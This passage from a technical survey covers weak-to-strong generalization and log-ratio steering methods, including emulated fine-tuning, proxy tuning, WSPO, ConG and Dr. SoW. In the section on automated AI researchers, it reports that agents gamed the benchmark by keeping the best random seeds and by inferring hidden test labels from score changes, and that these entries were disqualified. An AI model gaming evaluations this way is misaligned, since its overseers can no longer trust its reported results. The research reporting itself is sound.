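To discourage students from copying mistakes, Burns and colleagues changed what the student trains towards. Ordinary training uses cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probabilities move away from a target, and the target is the teacher's label. The auxiliary confidence loss mixes in the student's own answer:

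target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. If α is 0, the target is 0.3, and training pulls the student towards "no". If α is 0.75, the highest value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. That is slightly above the student's 0.8, so training strengthens its "yes" even though the teacher favours "no".

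Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student learned the task from the teacher before its own answers had much weight. They also set the rounding threshold so that half of the answers in each batch were rounded to "yes". This threshold relies on some knowledge of how the correct labels divide and is practical only when there are few possible answers.

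With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the new loss raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, and other methods worked better on the chess and preference tasks. The loss reinforces the student's answers whether they are right or wrong, so it can help only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its teacher.

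A student's improvement also depends on the kind of errors in its labels. Burns and colleagues compared equally accurate sets of labels with different errors. Students did much better than their labels when the errors were random, because there was no pattern to learn. They improved little when the errors were easy to reproduce. In an extreme test, Burns and colleagues wrote the teacher's answer into every prompt. The share of the performance gap that the student recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss.

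In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold with human teachers, because models that learn from human text may become very good at predicting what people would say, including their errors.

### Misfit and improvement

Burns and colleagues had noticed that students improved more when they disagreed more with their teachers. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this for tasks where the answer is a number. They call the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the weak labels the misfit. Under certain assumptions,

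student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where each error is the average squared difference from the truth. The student therefore improves on its teacher by at least the misfit.

The proof is geometric. It treats each possible way of answering the task as a point, with similar ways close together. The student can reach only the points it can build from the features it learned in pre-training. Training on weak labels takes it to the reachable point nearest the teacher.

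Suppose the reachable points form the horizontal axis, the truth is at (0, 0) and the teacher is at (3, 4). The student ends up at the nearest reachable point, (3, 0). The teacher's squared error is 9 + 16 = 25, the misfit between student and teacher is 16, and the student's squared error is 25 − 16 = 9. The student inherits only the horizontal part of the teacher's error because it cannot represent the vertical part.

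The general result requires the reachable set to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two reachable points stays inside the set. Every point on the line from the student to the truth is then reachable. The student is as near to the teacher as it can get, so a step along this line cannot bring it nearer. The angle at the student between the truth and the teacher is therefore at least 90 degrees. By the law of cosines, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. If the student in the example could reach only the points from 0 to 2 on the axis, it would stop at (2, 0). The misfit would be 17, so the bound on the student's error would be 25 − 17 = 8, and its actual error would be 4.

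Convexity holds when developers train only a final linear layer on fixed features, but generally not when they train a whole network. The theorem also assumes that the student can represent the truth exactly and that training finds the best fit to unlimited data. A second theorem drops these two assumptions and adds error terms, which shrink as the student's best possible answer approaches the truth and as the number of examples grows.

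In simulations, the student's improvement over its teacher matched the misfit almost exactly. The match was less close on Lipop, a dataset about a chemical property of molecules, where Charikar and colleagues trained one student with each of eight teachers. Every student's error was higher than its teacher's error minus the misfit, so the extra terms were not negligible. The teacher for which this difference was smallest still produced the best student, whose error was 1.07 compared with a predicted 0.90.

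Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to a wider group of losses that includes cross-entropy, so it also covers classification. They also relax the convexity assumption by studying weighted combinations of several strong models, with an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a similar bound for losses that compare probability distributions, and warns that a student trained for too long will overfit to the weak labels.

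The theorems' conclusion that the student is more accurate than its teacher depends on the assumption that the student can represent the truth. Disagreement alone doesn't show which model is right, since the misfit is the same either way. If the truth in the example were at (3, 4), the student would end up at the same point with the same misfit of 16, but the teacher would have no error and the student's error would be 16.

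Charikar and colleagues produced this reversal by using an eight-layer network as the teacher and a two-layer network as the student. The misfit then matched the accuracy that the student lost. They also found that when pre-training data was scarce, the two-layer network learned better features than the eight-layer one, and the large student did worse than its small teacher. Like the misfit, a log-ratio does not show which of the two models to trust.

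### What each model gets right

In the geometric account, training on weak labels filters out the teacher's errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that students also gain from correct answers that only the teacher would have given.

To test this, they needed a measure of how far two models make the same mistakes. Raw agreement is misleading, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

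similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. Two different wrong answers therefore count as disagreement. A similarity of zero means the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and higher values mean their mistakes overlap more.

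Goel and colleagues trained students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from teachers of 1 to 3 billion, in 12 pairs across 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. Students improved more on tasks where they had been less similar to their teachers before training, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation came from differences in accuracy between teacher and student. When Goel and colleagues controlled for those differences, it weakened to −0.35 but remained statistically significant.

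Goel and colleagues then compared each student with a copy trained on correct labels. When the copy was right and the teacher was wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it was using its own abilities, which the teacher's labels had brought out. When the copy was wrong and the teacher was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time. They attribute the 42.2% to knowledge from the teacher, but some of it may be chance, because on a yes-or-no question any answer that differs from the copy's wrong one is correct.

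| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Ceiling if the student also learned all that the teacher knew | 89.2% |

Before training, the larger model was less accurate on average than its small, specialised teacher, so it would have been a mistake to side with the larger model in every disagreement. The share of the gap that students recovered also depended on the ceiling used, at about 46% for the ordinary ceiling and 33% for the higher one.

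Goel and colleagues also compared 130 publicly available models and found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend continues, capable models will have less to learn from one another, and their disagreements will reveal fewer of their errors. The evidence is correlational, since nobody has found a way to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

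### A very small model as a preference labeller

The poor results on reward modelling suggest that weak models judge human preferences badly. Tao and Li (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, using Meta's OPT-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, as the teacher.

They trained the teacher with SFT and then DPO on half of a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. To choose the better answer in each pair from the other half, they used the teacher's implicit reward, which is the log-ratio of an answer's probability after DPO to its probability before. This reward compares two versions of the same small model, and "strong" refers to the one with preference training. They trained some larger students on these labels and others on the human labels for the same pairs, and compared them using a separate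 large reward model to score their answers.

| Student | Score with the small model's labels | Score with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |

The two kinds of student were about equal when GPT-4 judged them, even though the small model had agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs.

The small model mostly disagreed with people when the two answers were close in quality. Where it agreed with them, the chosen answer scored 2.27 points higher than the rejected one on average. Where it disagreed, its choice scored only 0.36 points lower on average, and in 44.3% of these cases it scored higher. Many of the disagreements therefore did the student little harm. When Tao and Li trained a student only on the pairs where the small model had disagreed with people, it scored 4.01, 1.79 points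 above the untrained model. Part of that gain may come from SFT on the chosen answers, which would teach a base model to respond to users whichever answer was chosen.

The labeller's size made little difference, and it mattered less than training the labeller on the preferences. Students trained on labels from OPT-1.3B scored 4.78, and those trained on labels from a model based on Llama 3 8B scored 4.91. Labels from GPT-4, which was prompted but not trained on these preferences, led to a score of 4.52.

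Tao and Li present their results as a challenge to Burns and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Burns and colleagues counted how often a student predicted the human choice, which penalises the student for disagreeing with arbitrary choices between similar answers. Tao and Li measured the quality of students' written answers. A labeller can do badly on the first measure and well enough on the second.

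However, Tao and Li used other models to judge quality, and such judges have biases. Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges and found that all of them gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

### Teachers on unfamiliar data

In all these experiments, the teacher labelled examples like those it had learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) instead trained teachers on ordinary photographs and had them label corrupted images. The student became less accurate than its teacher for 11 of the 19 types of corruption.

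Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak teachers and learns how much weight to give each one. The student first trains only on examples where all the teachers agree. Training then alternates between updating the student and adjusting the weights to bring the combined labels closer to the student's predictions. The most accurate teacher usually ended up with the highest weight, although the method never used correct labels. On three image datasets with shifts of this kind, the average share recovered was 1.8% with one teacher, 10.4% with a simple average of three, and 16.1% with RAVEN using three.

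Jeon and colleagues also tested preferences. They trained teachers with half a billion parameters on choices about helpfulness, then used them to label pairs about harmlessness for a student with 7 billion. With GPT-4o as judge, ordinary training on one teacher's labels recovered 22% of the gap and RAVEN recovered 59%. When the teachers were trained on harmlessness data instead, the figures were 23% and 53%. The mismatch between helpfulness and harmlessness seems to have had little effect, but the students in the first test had three times as much training data, which may have hidden some of the effect.

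### AI agents as researchers

In 2026, Anthropic tried using AI agents to find better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a place to run experiments and a shared forum, and started each copy with a different vague idea. The teacher was Alibaba's Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The student was larger and from a newer generation, but only the teacher had been through chat training. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

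Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. The agents reached 97% in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Without the different starting ideas, the agents soon converged on similar methods and did much worse, though still almost three times as well as the researchers.

The 97% probably overestimates how well the method would do on new data. The agents could never see the test labels directly, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On coding problems, agents ran the code to check whether it was correct, which made both teacher and student unnecessary. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries.

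Several of the successful methods used the student's own knowledge to decide which weak labels to trust:

- **Consistency search**, which recovered 93%, looks inside the student for a signal that gives the same verdict when the two answers swap places. This signal divides the pairs into two groups without showing which verdict is right, so the method picks the direction that agrees with most of the weak labels. It then trains mainly on pairs where the signal and the weak label agree, and finally adjusts the student to make its verdicts more confident and consistent.
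- **Label correction**, which recovered 78%, treats each weak label as an unreliable report of the true one. It estimates when the teacher tends to be wrong and uses Bayes' rule to combine its label with the student's own initial judgement.
- **Overlap density**, which recovered 75%, keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the way the student groups similar examples.

A simpler method, which trained first on the labels that the teacher was most confident about and then on all of them, recovered 68%.

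Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on new tasks, allowing changes only to their settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematics and 47% in checking code. The code result was about twice what the researchers' methods had achieved. The second method recovered 75% in mathematics but made results worse on code. It depended heavily on the student's initial answers, which were much less accurate for code.

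The agents' approach has since spread to other problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that agents found training methods that significantly reduced ten measured failures, including deception and sycophancy.

Label correction worked less well on a much larger model. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with data about which answers people found helpful, performance rose by only half a point, which is within the margin of noise. The model's initial preferences between the two answers were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect this was because they had the model choose between A and B in a single token, without reasoning first.

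## Emulated fine-tuning and the separate effects of size and training

A large chat model differs from a small base model in both size and training, so comparing the two cannot show which difference makes an answer better. Emulated fine-tuning separates the two effects by combining a large base model, which has only learned to predict text, with both the base and fine-tuned versions of a small model. Mitchell and colleagues used it to estimate how a model would behave if it were pre-trained at one size and fine-tuned at another.

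### One sum, two readings

For each candidate token, the method adds a log-ratio from the small models to the large model's log-probability:

score = log p(large base) + [log p(small tuned) − log p(small base)]

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The part in brackets is a training contrast, in which "strong" means fine-tuned. In a different order, the same three terms give

score = log p(small tuned) + [log p(large base) − log p(small base)]

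The brackets now compare two base models of different sizes, and "strong" means larger. The two lines give the same score for any given token. The first adds the effects of fine-tuning to a large base model, and the second adds the effects of extra size to a small tuned model.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place, but not reliably the right one. The large base model gives the right city a higher probability than the wrong one, but also gives a high probability to his year of birth. The table uses invented probabilities to show the arithmetic.

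| Answer | Large base | Small tuned | Small base | Training contrast | Size contrast | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (correct) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Another city | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | −1.61 | 0.10 |
| 1955 (year of birth) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −2.30 | 0 | 0.05 |

The training contrast strongly penalises the year but slightly favours the wrong city. The size contrast favours Paris over the wrong city but ranks the year second, although a year doesn't answer the question. Combining the two contrasts gives Paris a probability of 0.84, while no single model gives it more than 0.45.

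The emulated model matches a fine-tuned large model only if fine-tuning would change the large model's log-probabilities by the same amounts as it changes the small model's. The method is also approximate because it normalises the probabilities one token at a time, whereas the exact version requires summing over all possible answers.

Unlike contrastive decoding, this method works without a plausibility rule. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring the size contrast for tokens to which the small tuned model assigned low probability. The mildest filter reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per answer, but stricter ones raised them to about 0.35. The method probably doesn't need the rule because the small tuned model's log-probability remains in the sum, so a token with very low probability under that model needs a very large size contrast to become likely.

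### Scaling pre-training and fine-tuning separately

Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on three model families. Two of them, Meta's Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters) and Falcon (7 and 180 billion), had their own chat versions. For the third, the original Llama, they used base models of 7 and 65 billion parameters and the Vicuna chat models, the largest of which had only 33 billion. The prompts were 256 requests from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

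For each family, Mitchell and colleagues compared four systems: the small tuned model, the large tuned model and two emulated ones. "Up-scaling" combined large-scale pre-training with small-scale fine-tuning, as in the formulas above. "Down-scaling" combined small-scale pre-training with large-scale fine-tuning by adding the large models' training contrast to the small base model. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and estimated its helpfulness, which they defined as the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied with it.

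Both measures use a scale where the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1. Averaged over model families and datasets, up-scaling achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factuality and a smaller share of the improvement in helpfulness. Down-scaling mainly improved helpfulness. Factuality therefore depended more on the scale of pre-training, and helpfulness more on the scale of fine-tuning.

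On the second reading of the sum, the up-scaled system is the small tuned model plus the size contrast between the base models, so that contrast must account for the gain in factuality. The down-scaled system is the large tuned model minus the same contrast, and its losses are also mostly in factuality.

Adding the size contrast barely changed the small model's predictions at most tokens, and the larger changes occurred where one would expect knowledge to matter. In one answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, the predictions changed most at the number of calories and at the word "weight".

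This supports the earlier expectation that a size contrast mainly favours accurate answers and gives weaker guidance on whether an answer does what the user asked. In the experiment, that guidance came from the small tuned model, which was still part of the sum. A score from two base models alone would lack it, as in the year-of-birth example in the table.

### How far the 2023 result goes

The evidence for the split between factuality and helpfulness is suggestive but limited. GPT-4 and crowdworkers agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error. Mitchell and colleagues checked 30 of the disagreements and found GPT-4 correct in 77% of them, which supports the factuality scores. They did not check the helpfulness scores in a similar way.

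Of the three model families, only the Llama 2 chat models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Vicuna and the Falcon chat models learned by imitating conversations, so their training contrast reflected imitation of good answers rather than a comparison of better and worse ones. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to teach mathematics and code, so a training contrast between recent models may reflect more skill and less style than it did in 2023.

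Newer evidence points the same way, though it comes from varying the amount of pre-training, not model size. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) followed language models through further pre-training on clinical text. In the Qwen2.5 family, scores for helpfulness, clarity and engagement rose early and then levelled off, while factuality kept rising throughout. But more pre-training doesn't improve factuality in every model. In the newer Qwen3 family, factuality barely changed in the 8-billion-parameter model and rose most in the smallest one.

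### Proxy tuning

In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the same sum on standard benchmarks. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base and chat models to steer the 13- and 70-billion-parameter base models. Proxy tuning closed 91% of the average gap between the base model and Meta's chat model at 13 billion parameters, and 88% at 70 billion.

These averages mostly measure the effect of training, because they start from a base model that seldom answers the question. Comparing the result with the small chat model isolates the effect of size.

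| Model | Open-ended instructions (AlpacaFarm win rate) | Math problems (GSM8K accuracy) | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA, multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 3.7% | 9.6% | 42.3% |
| 7B chat | 82.5% | 23.0% | 55.9% |
| 70B base, proxy-tuned | 88.0% | 32.0% | 59.2% |
| 70B chat | 90.4% | 51.8% | 68.3% |

The size contrast raised the win rate on open-ended instructions by 5.5 points from the small chat model's 82.5%, closing about 70% of the gap between the two chat models. On mathematics and misconceptions, it closed only about 30% of the gap. These results fit the earlier split poorly, because the win rate is the measure closest to helpfulness. At 13 billion parameters, however, the win rate rose by less than a point. Greater accuracy could also explain part of the gain, since answers with fewer errors may win more comparisons.

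Other tests better fit the idea that size and training have separate effects. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on trivia questions, it scored 55.8%. Adding the 70-billion-parameter model's size contrast raised this to 62.7%, almost as high as the 63.1% of a 70-billion-parameter model with the same fine-tuning. For a small model fine-tuned on GSM8K, the size contrast gave only about half of the possible improvement. Extra size seems to have improved factual knowledge more than reasoning.

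On code, the size contrast usually lowered scores. The small model was a version of Llama 2 with extensive further training on Python. Given ten attempts at each problem, it solved 68.9% of one set and 53.6% of another. Adding the 13-billion-parameter model's size contrast reduced these scores to 65.7% and 42.8%, while the 70-billion-parameter model's contrast gave 70.7% and 50.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that more general pre-training does not help a model that already has specialised training. A size contrast can therefore favour worse answers when the task depends on knowledge that neither base model learned well.

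They also looked at which tokens the training contrast made more probable in the 13-billion-parameter model. In answers to math problems, it raised the probability of tokens on the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up a calculation, by an average of 0.131. On the right, where only one result is correct, the average increase was 0.056. On TruthfulQA, the largest increases were for words in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". These patterns suggest chat training mainly changed reasoning and style.

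The difference between a model before and after training can also carry knowledge if the training supplied it. Liu and colleagues further trained the 7-billion-parameter model on news articles relevant to a set of questions about recent events, then used the difference between the two versions to adjust GPT-3.5's choice among four answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the small model scored only 37.2% after its extra training. The small pair was useful because only one of the two had been trained on the relevant news, and neither needed to be better than GPT-3.5.

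*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes the need for a shared vocabulary by combining the models' predictions for bytes instead of tokens. It used a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to steer the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, which then performed better than either the unsteered Llama model or the tuned OLMo 2 model.

### Searching with the small pair's log-ratio

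The small pair can also choose between pieces of text the large model has already written. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps several partial answers at once. The large model writes several continuations of each, usually a few tokens long. The search scores every extended answer by the small pair's log-ratio, keeps the highest-scoring ones and repeats until the answers are complete.

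In one of the paper's examples, the search keeps two partial film reviews and samples two continuations of each. The continuations "like the fun story" and "liked the nice play" score 5.1 and 4.7, while "hate the boring plot" and "found it too long" score 0.8 and 0.4, so the search keeps the two positive ones. The large model's probabilities affect the search only through the text it generates, so the method needs neither a shared vocabulary nor access to the large model's logits.

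Zhou and colleagues justify scoring unfinished answers with a theoretical result. If the small model has been optimally trained, the log-ratio so far tracks the expected reward for the completed answer. Real small models are only approximately optimal.

The main test used Zephyr 7B before and after DPO, so the "strong" model in the pair is the preference-trained one. The large models already had instruction training. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the large models' answers to its own on AlpacaEval 2, after correcting for length.

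| Large model | Alone | With weak-to-strong search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 16.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.9% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.0% | 20.1% |

Zephyr won only about 10% of comparisons, so its answers would have been poor examples for Llama 3 70B to imitate. But the difference between Zephyr's two versions still improved the larger model's answers.

Emulated fine-tuning with the same small models brought little or no improvement over the large models, as did sampling several complete answers and picking the one with the highest log-ratio. Zhou and colleagues describe both methods as mainly interpolating between the weak and strong models. The ranking could change where only the choice of words mattered. Emulated fine-tuning with a carefully chosen strength did better than search at making film reviews positive, but worse at summarisation.

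### Training the large model to match the shift

Steering requires several models every time someone asks a question. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, instead train the large model to make the same kind of change that alignment made in the small one. The method, WSPO, minimises the average over training answers of

(1 / length) × [γ × large model's log-ratio − small model's log-ratio]²

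Each log-ratio compares a model with its own starting version, and the small model's log-ratio stays fixed during training. If the small model's log-ratio for an answer is 2, the large model's should become 2 when γ is 1 and 4 when γ is 0.5, so a lower γ means a larger change to the large model. With γ at 1, the target is the emulated fine-tuning sum for a whole answer, except that the loss leaves out the normalising constant.

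WSPO needs no preference pairs, because it learns from the score of each answer separately. A toy experiment shows that it can transfer an arbitrary preference. Zhu and colleagues rewarded a small model for writing summaries with lengths between 20 and 30, then used its log-ratio to train a larger one. The larger model learned to keep its summaries within that range about as well as a model trained directly on the reward.

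In the main test, they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with DPO and used the resulting shift to train Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 39.7% | 30.7% |
| After DPO on the original preference data | 39.3% | 32.1% |
| After WSPO | 49.6% | 47.0% |

The small model's own win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, had risen only from 2.4% to 4.0%. Zhu and colleagues describe the large model's greater gain as amplification but don't explain it. Measured in odds of winning, however, the small model improved slightly more, by a factor of about 1.7 compared with 1.5 for the large model. On AlpacaEval 2, the large model's odds rose more, by a factor of 2 compared with 1.75 for the small model. The transfer is still impressive, but comparing percentage points exaggerates the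 amplification.

A half-billion-parameter model also produced a useful shift, raising the large model to 45.0% on Arena-Hard, even though DPO had not improved the smaller model itself. A small model may therefore learn a preference that it is not capable enough to act on.

The model version from which the training contrast started also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues applied the shift from Qwen2-1.5B's base version to its instruction-tuned one, the large base model's Arena-Hard score rose only from 7.7% to 9.3%. They take this as a sign that supervised fine-tuning supplies knowledge that the shift cannot. Proxy tuning transferred a similar shift very well, but it was tested on easier instructions and used a far better small chat model, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

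### Contrastive answers as training data

ConG, the method in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, uses written answers to pass a small model's preference to a larger student. The small models are the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, and the students are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct. ConG contrasts a small model before and after DPO, so "strong" means better aligned in that contrast but larger when it describes the student.

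ConG generates each training answer from the small pair. Among tokens that pass the usual plausibility rule, it picks the one with the highest value of

α × log p(after) + (1 − α) × [log p(after) − log p(before)]

This is the weighted form of contrastive decoding again, with the aligned small model as the expert and its earlier version as the amateur. The contrast coefficient α ranges from 0, where the method picks the token with the highest log-ratio, to 1, where it picks the aligned model's most probable token.

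Training then has two stages:

1. The student imitates the contrastive answers through SFT.
2. The student writes an ordinary answer to each prompt. DPO treats the contrastive answer as chosen and the student's answer as rejected, with the student from the first stage as the reference model.

The first stage makes the student's writing resemble the contrastive answers, so that the pairs in the second stage differ less in superficial features. ConG assumes that the contrastive answer is better because the student can't imitate its teacher perfectly and should score lower on the small pair's log-ratio. That argument applies on average, but for a particular prompt, the larger student's answer may contain correct information that the small model lacks, and the second stage would still train against that answer.

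The main results combine four win rates from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard into an average. Two of the four correct for length or style.

| Training of the larger model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| SFT on the small model's answers, before its DPO | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| SFT on the small model's answers, after its DPO | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 25.3 | 16.0 |
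| WSPO, modified | 25.6 | 18.1 |
| Tao and Li's weak labelling | 43.5 | 32.6 |
| ConG, first stage only | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| ConG, both stages | 52.7 | 41.6 |

The most informative comparison is between ConG's first stage and SFT on ordinary answers from the same aligned small model. Contrastive generation improved the Qwen student's average by 12.1 points and the Llama student's by 9.5. The result for WSPO is less informative because the ConG experiments replaced WSPO's training answers with the small model's own to avoid outside data. The paper acknowledges that this made WSPO perform worse.

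The students did best with a moderate contrast, at α between 0.3 and 0.5. Scores from a separate reward model for the small models' answers stayed fairly high for α between 0 and 0.5, then fell sharply as α rose further and the contrast weakened. The main experiments used an α of 0.5 for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama.

Some of the improvement probably comes from longer answers. On AlpacaEval 2, the Qwen student's raw win rate rose by 21.7 points, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 10.7. The Llama student's gains were 13.1 and 10.2 points, so length seems to have mattered less there. Human raters judged a tenth of the material and ranked the methods in the same order as the automatic judges. Their average score for the Qwen student was 55.2, up from 38.3 before training. Most work on such contrasts has less direct evidence about human preferences.

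ConG still needs a reward model. In the experiments, each small model wrote five answers per prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model selected the best and worst for aligning the small model with DPO. The contrast therefore passes on the reward model's preferences. The experiments don't show whether ConG is better than training the larger student directly with the same reward model, because they don't include that baseline.

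Because the student learns from text, it can come from a different model family than its teacher. The Qwen student averaged 51.7 with a Llama 3.2 teacher, slightly lower than with a Qwen teacher. The Llama student scored 42.8 with a Qwen teacher, slightly higher than with a Llama teacher. Within a family, teachers closer in size to the student gave larger gains. This is consistent with the finding that contrastive decoding benefits from a large difference in size, because the models ConG contrasts are the same size and the size gap here is between them and the student.

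### The same sum in image and video generators

Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, extend the method to flow models, which generate images or video much as diffusion models do. At each step, such a model predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the noisy image should change. Their method, AlignGraft, uses

guided velocity = large + w × (small aligned − small unaligned)

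The weight w sets the strength of the alignment. When all three models are trained with the same noising process, the velocity difference corresponds exactly to the small pair's log-ratio at each noise level. Xie and colleagues also describe the sum as either adding alignment to a large model or adding the benefits of size to a small aligned one.

Steering the 8-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with an aligned 2.5-billion-parameter model from the same family raised its score on GenEval from 0.68 to 0.90. GenEval automatically tests whether an image contains the requested objects in the requested arrangement. The large model's score for placing objects correctly rose from 0.28 to 0.91. However, the small aligned model scored 0.93 overall, so viewed as an addition to that model, the size contrast slightly reduced performance. When the small model was aligned to a predictor of human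 preferences, the combination scored higher than either model alone. As in language models, whether extra size helps an aligned model depends on the task.

AlignGraft also worked between two FLUX image models of equal size. Applying the change that alignment had made in one model to the other raised the second model's score on a preference predictor by 70% as much as alignment had raised the first's. The effect of training can therefore transfer between models without any difference in size. In the Wan family of video models, the difference between an aligned and an unaligned 1.3-billion-parameter model improved a 14-billion-parameter model.

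These results rely on automatic scores, often from the same scorer used to align the small model. Most scores peaked at a moderate w and fell with stronger guidance, so a higher log-ratio did not always mean a better image.

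## Dr. SoW and the log-ratio as a preference labeller

Emulated fine-tuning and its successors use the log-ratio between two small models to steer or train a larger one. The log-ratio can also replace the person who compares two finished answers. Xu and colleagues at Red Hat proposed this in November 2024 and called it Dr. SoW, short for "density ratio of strong over weak". Given two answers to a prompt, Dr. SoW labels the one with the higher log-ratio as the chosen answer in a preference pair.

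DPO's implicit reward is a special case of the log-ratio in which the weak model is the strong model's own reference model. Xu and colleagues allow any two models from one family if the strong one is better aligned, which they measure by win rate on Arena-Hard. The models they tested within each family were the same size, 8 billion parameters for Llama 3 and 7 billion for Mistral. The results therefore support using a difference in training as the signal, but they don't show whether a difference in size would work.

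### Accuracy across 221 pairings

The main test was *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models. It has 2,850 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer that people have checked. The prompts cover ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The overall score is the average accuracy across the four categories, and guessing would score 50%.

Xu and colleagues collected ten Llama and eleven Mistral models. Each group contained a base model, an SFT model and several models trained on preferences by different methods. The Llama models' Arena-Hard scores ranged from 0 for the base model to 22.3 for Meta's instruction-tuned model, and the SFT model scored 3.3.

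The log-ratio's accuracy on RewardBench rose with the difference between the two models' Arena-Hard scores and was about 50% when the difference was near zero. Xu and colleagues call this the strong-over-weak hypothesis. When the weak model was a base or SFT model, nearly any preference-trained model worked as the strong one, regardless of the training method.

The 221 pairings provide less evidence than their number suggests. The 100 Llama and 121 Mistral pairings match the number of ways to put every model in both roles, including against itself. Swapping two models reverses the sign of every log-ratio, so a pairing with 70% accuracy has 30% accuracy in reverse. A model paired with itself gives every answer a score of zero. That leaves 45 distinct Llama pairs and 55 distinct Mistral pairs. The symmetry between a pairing and its reverse would also make a straight line fitted to all the points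 cross 50% at a gap of zero, regardless of the models. It doesn't guarantee an upward slope, so the slope does support the hypothesis.

Meta's instruction-tuned model had the highest Arena-Hard score of the Llama models, but the log-ratios that used it were less accurate than that score would predict. Meta trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. Xu and colleagues suspect that its Arena-Hard score came from more intensive SFT, not from better alignment with human preferences. If so, Arena-Hard is an imperfect guide to choosing a pair, because the score reflects ability as well as alignment.

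The model's training history may also matter. The other preference-trained Llama models all started from the same SFT model, while Meta's was trained separately, so its log-ratio to any of the others includes differences unrelated to preferences. If the weak model is an SFT model, Xu and colleagues recommend using a preference-trained version of it as the strong model.

### Which weak model to subtract

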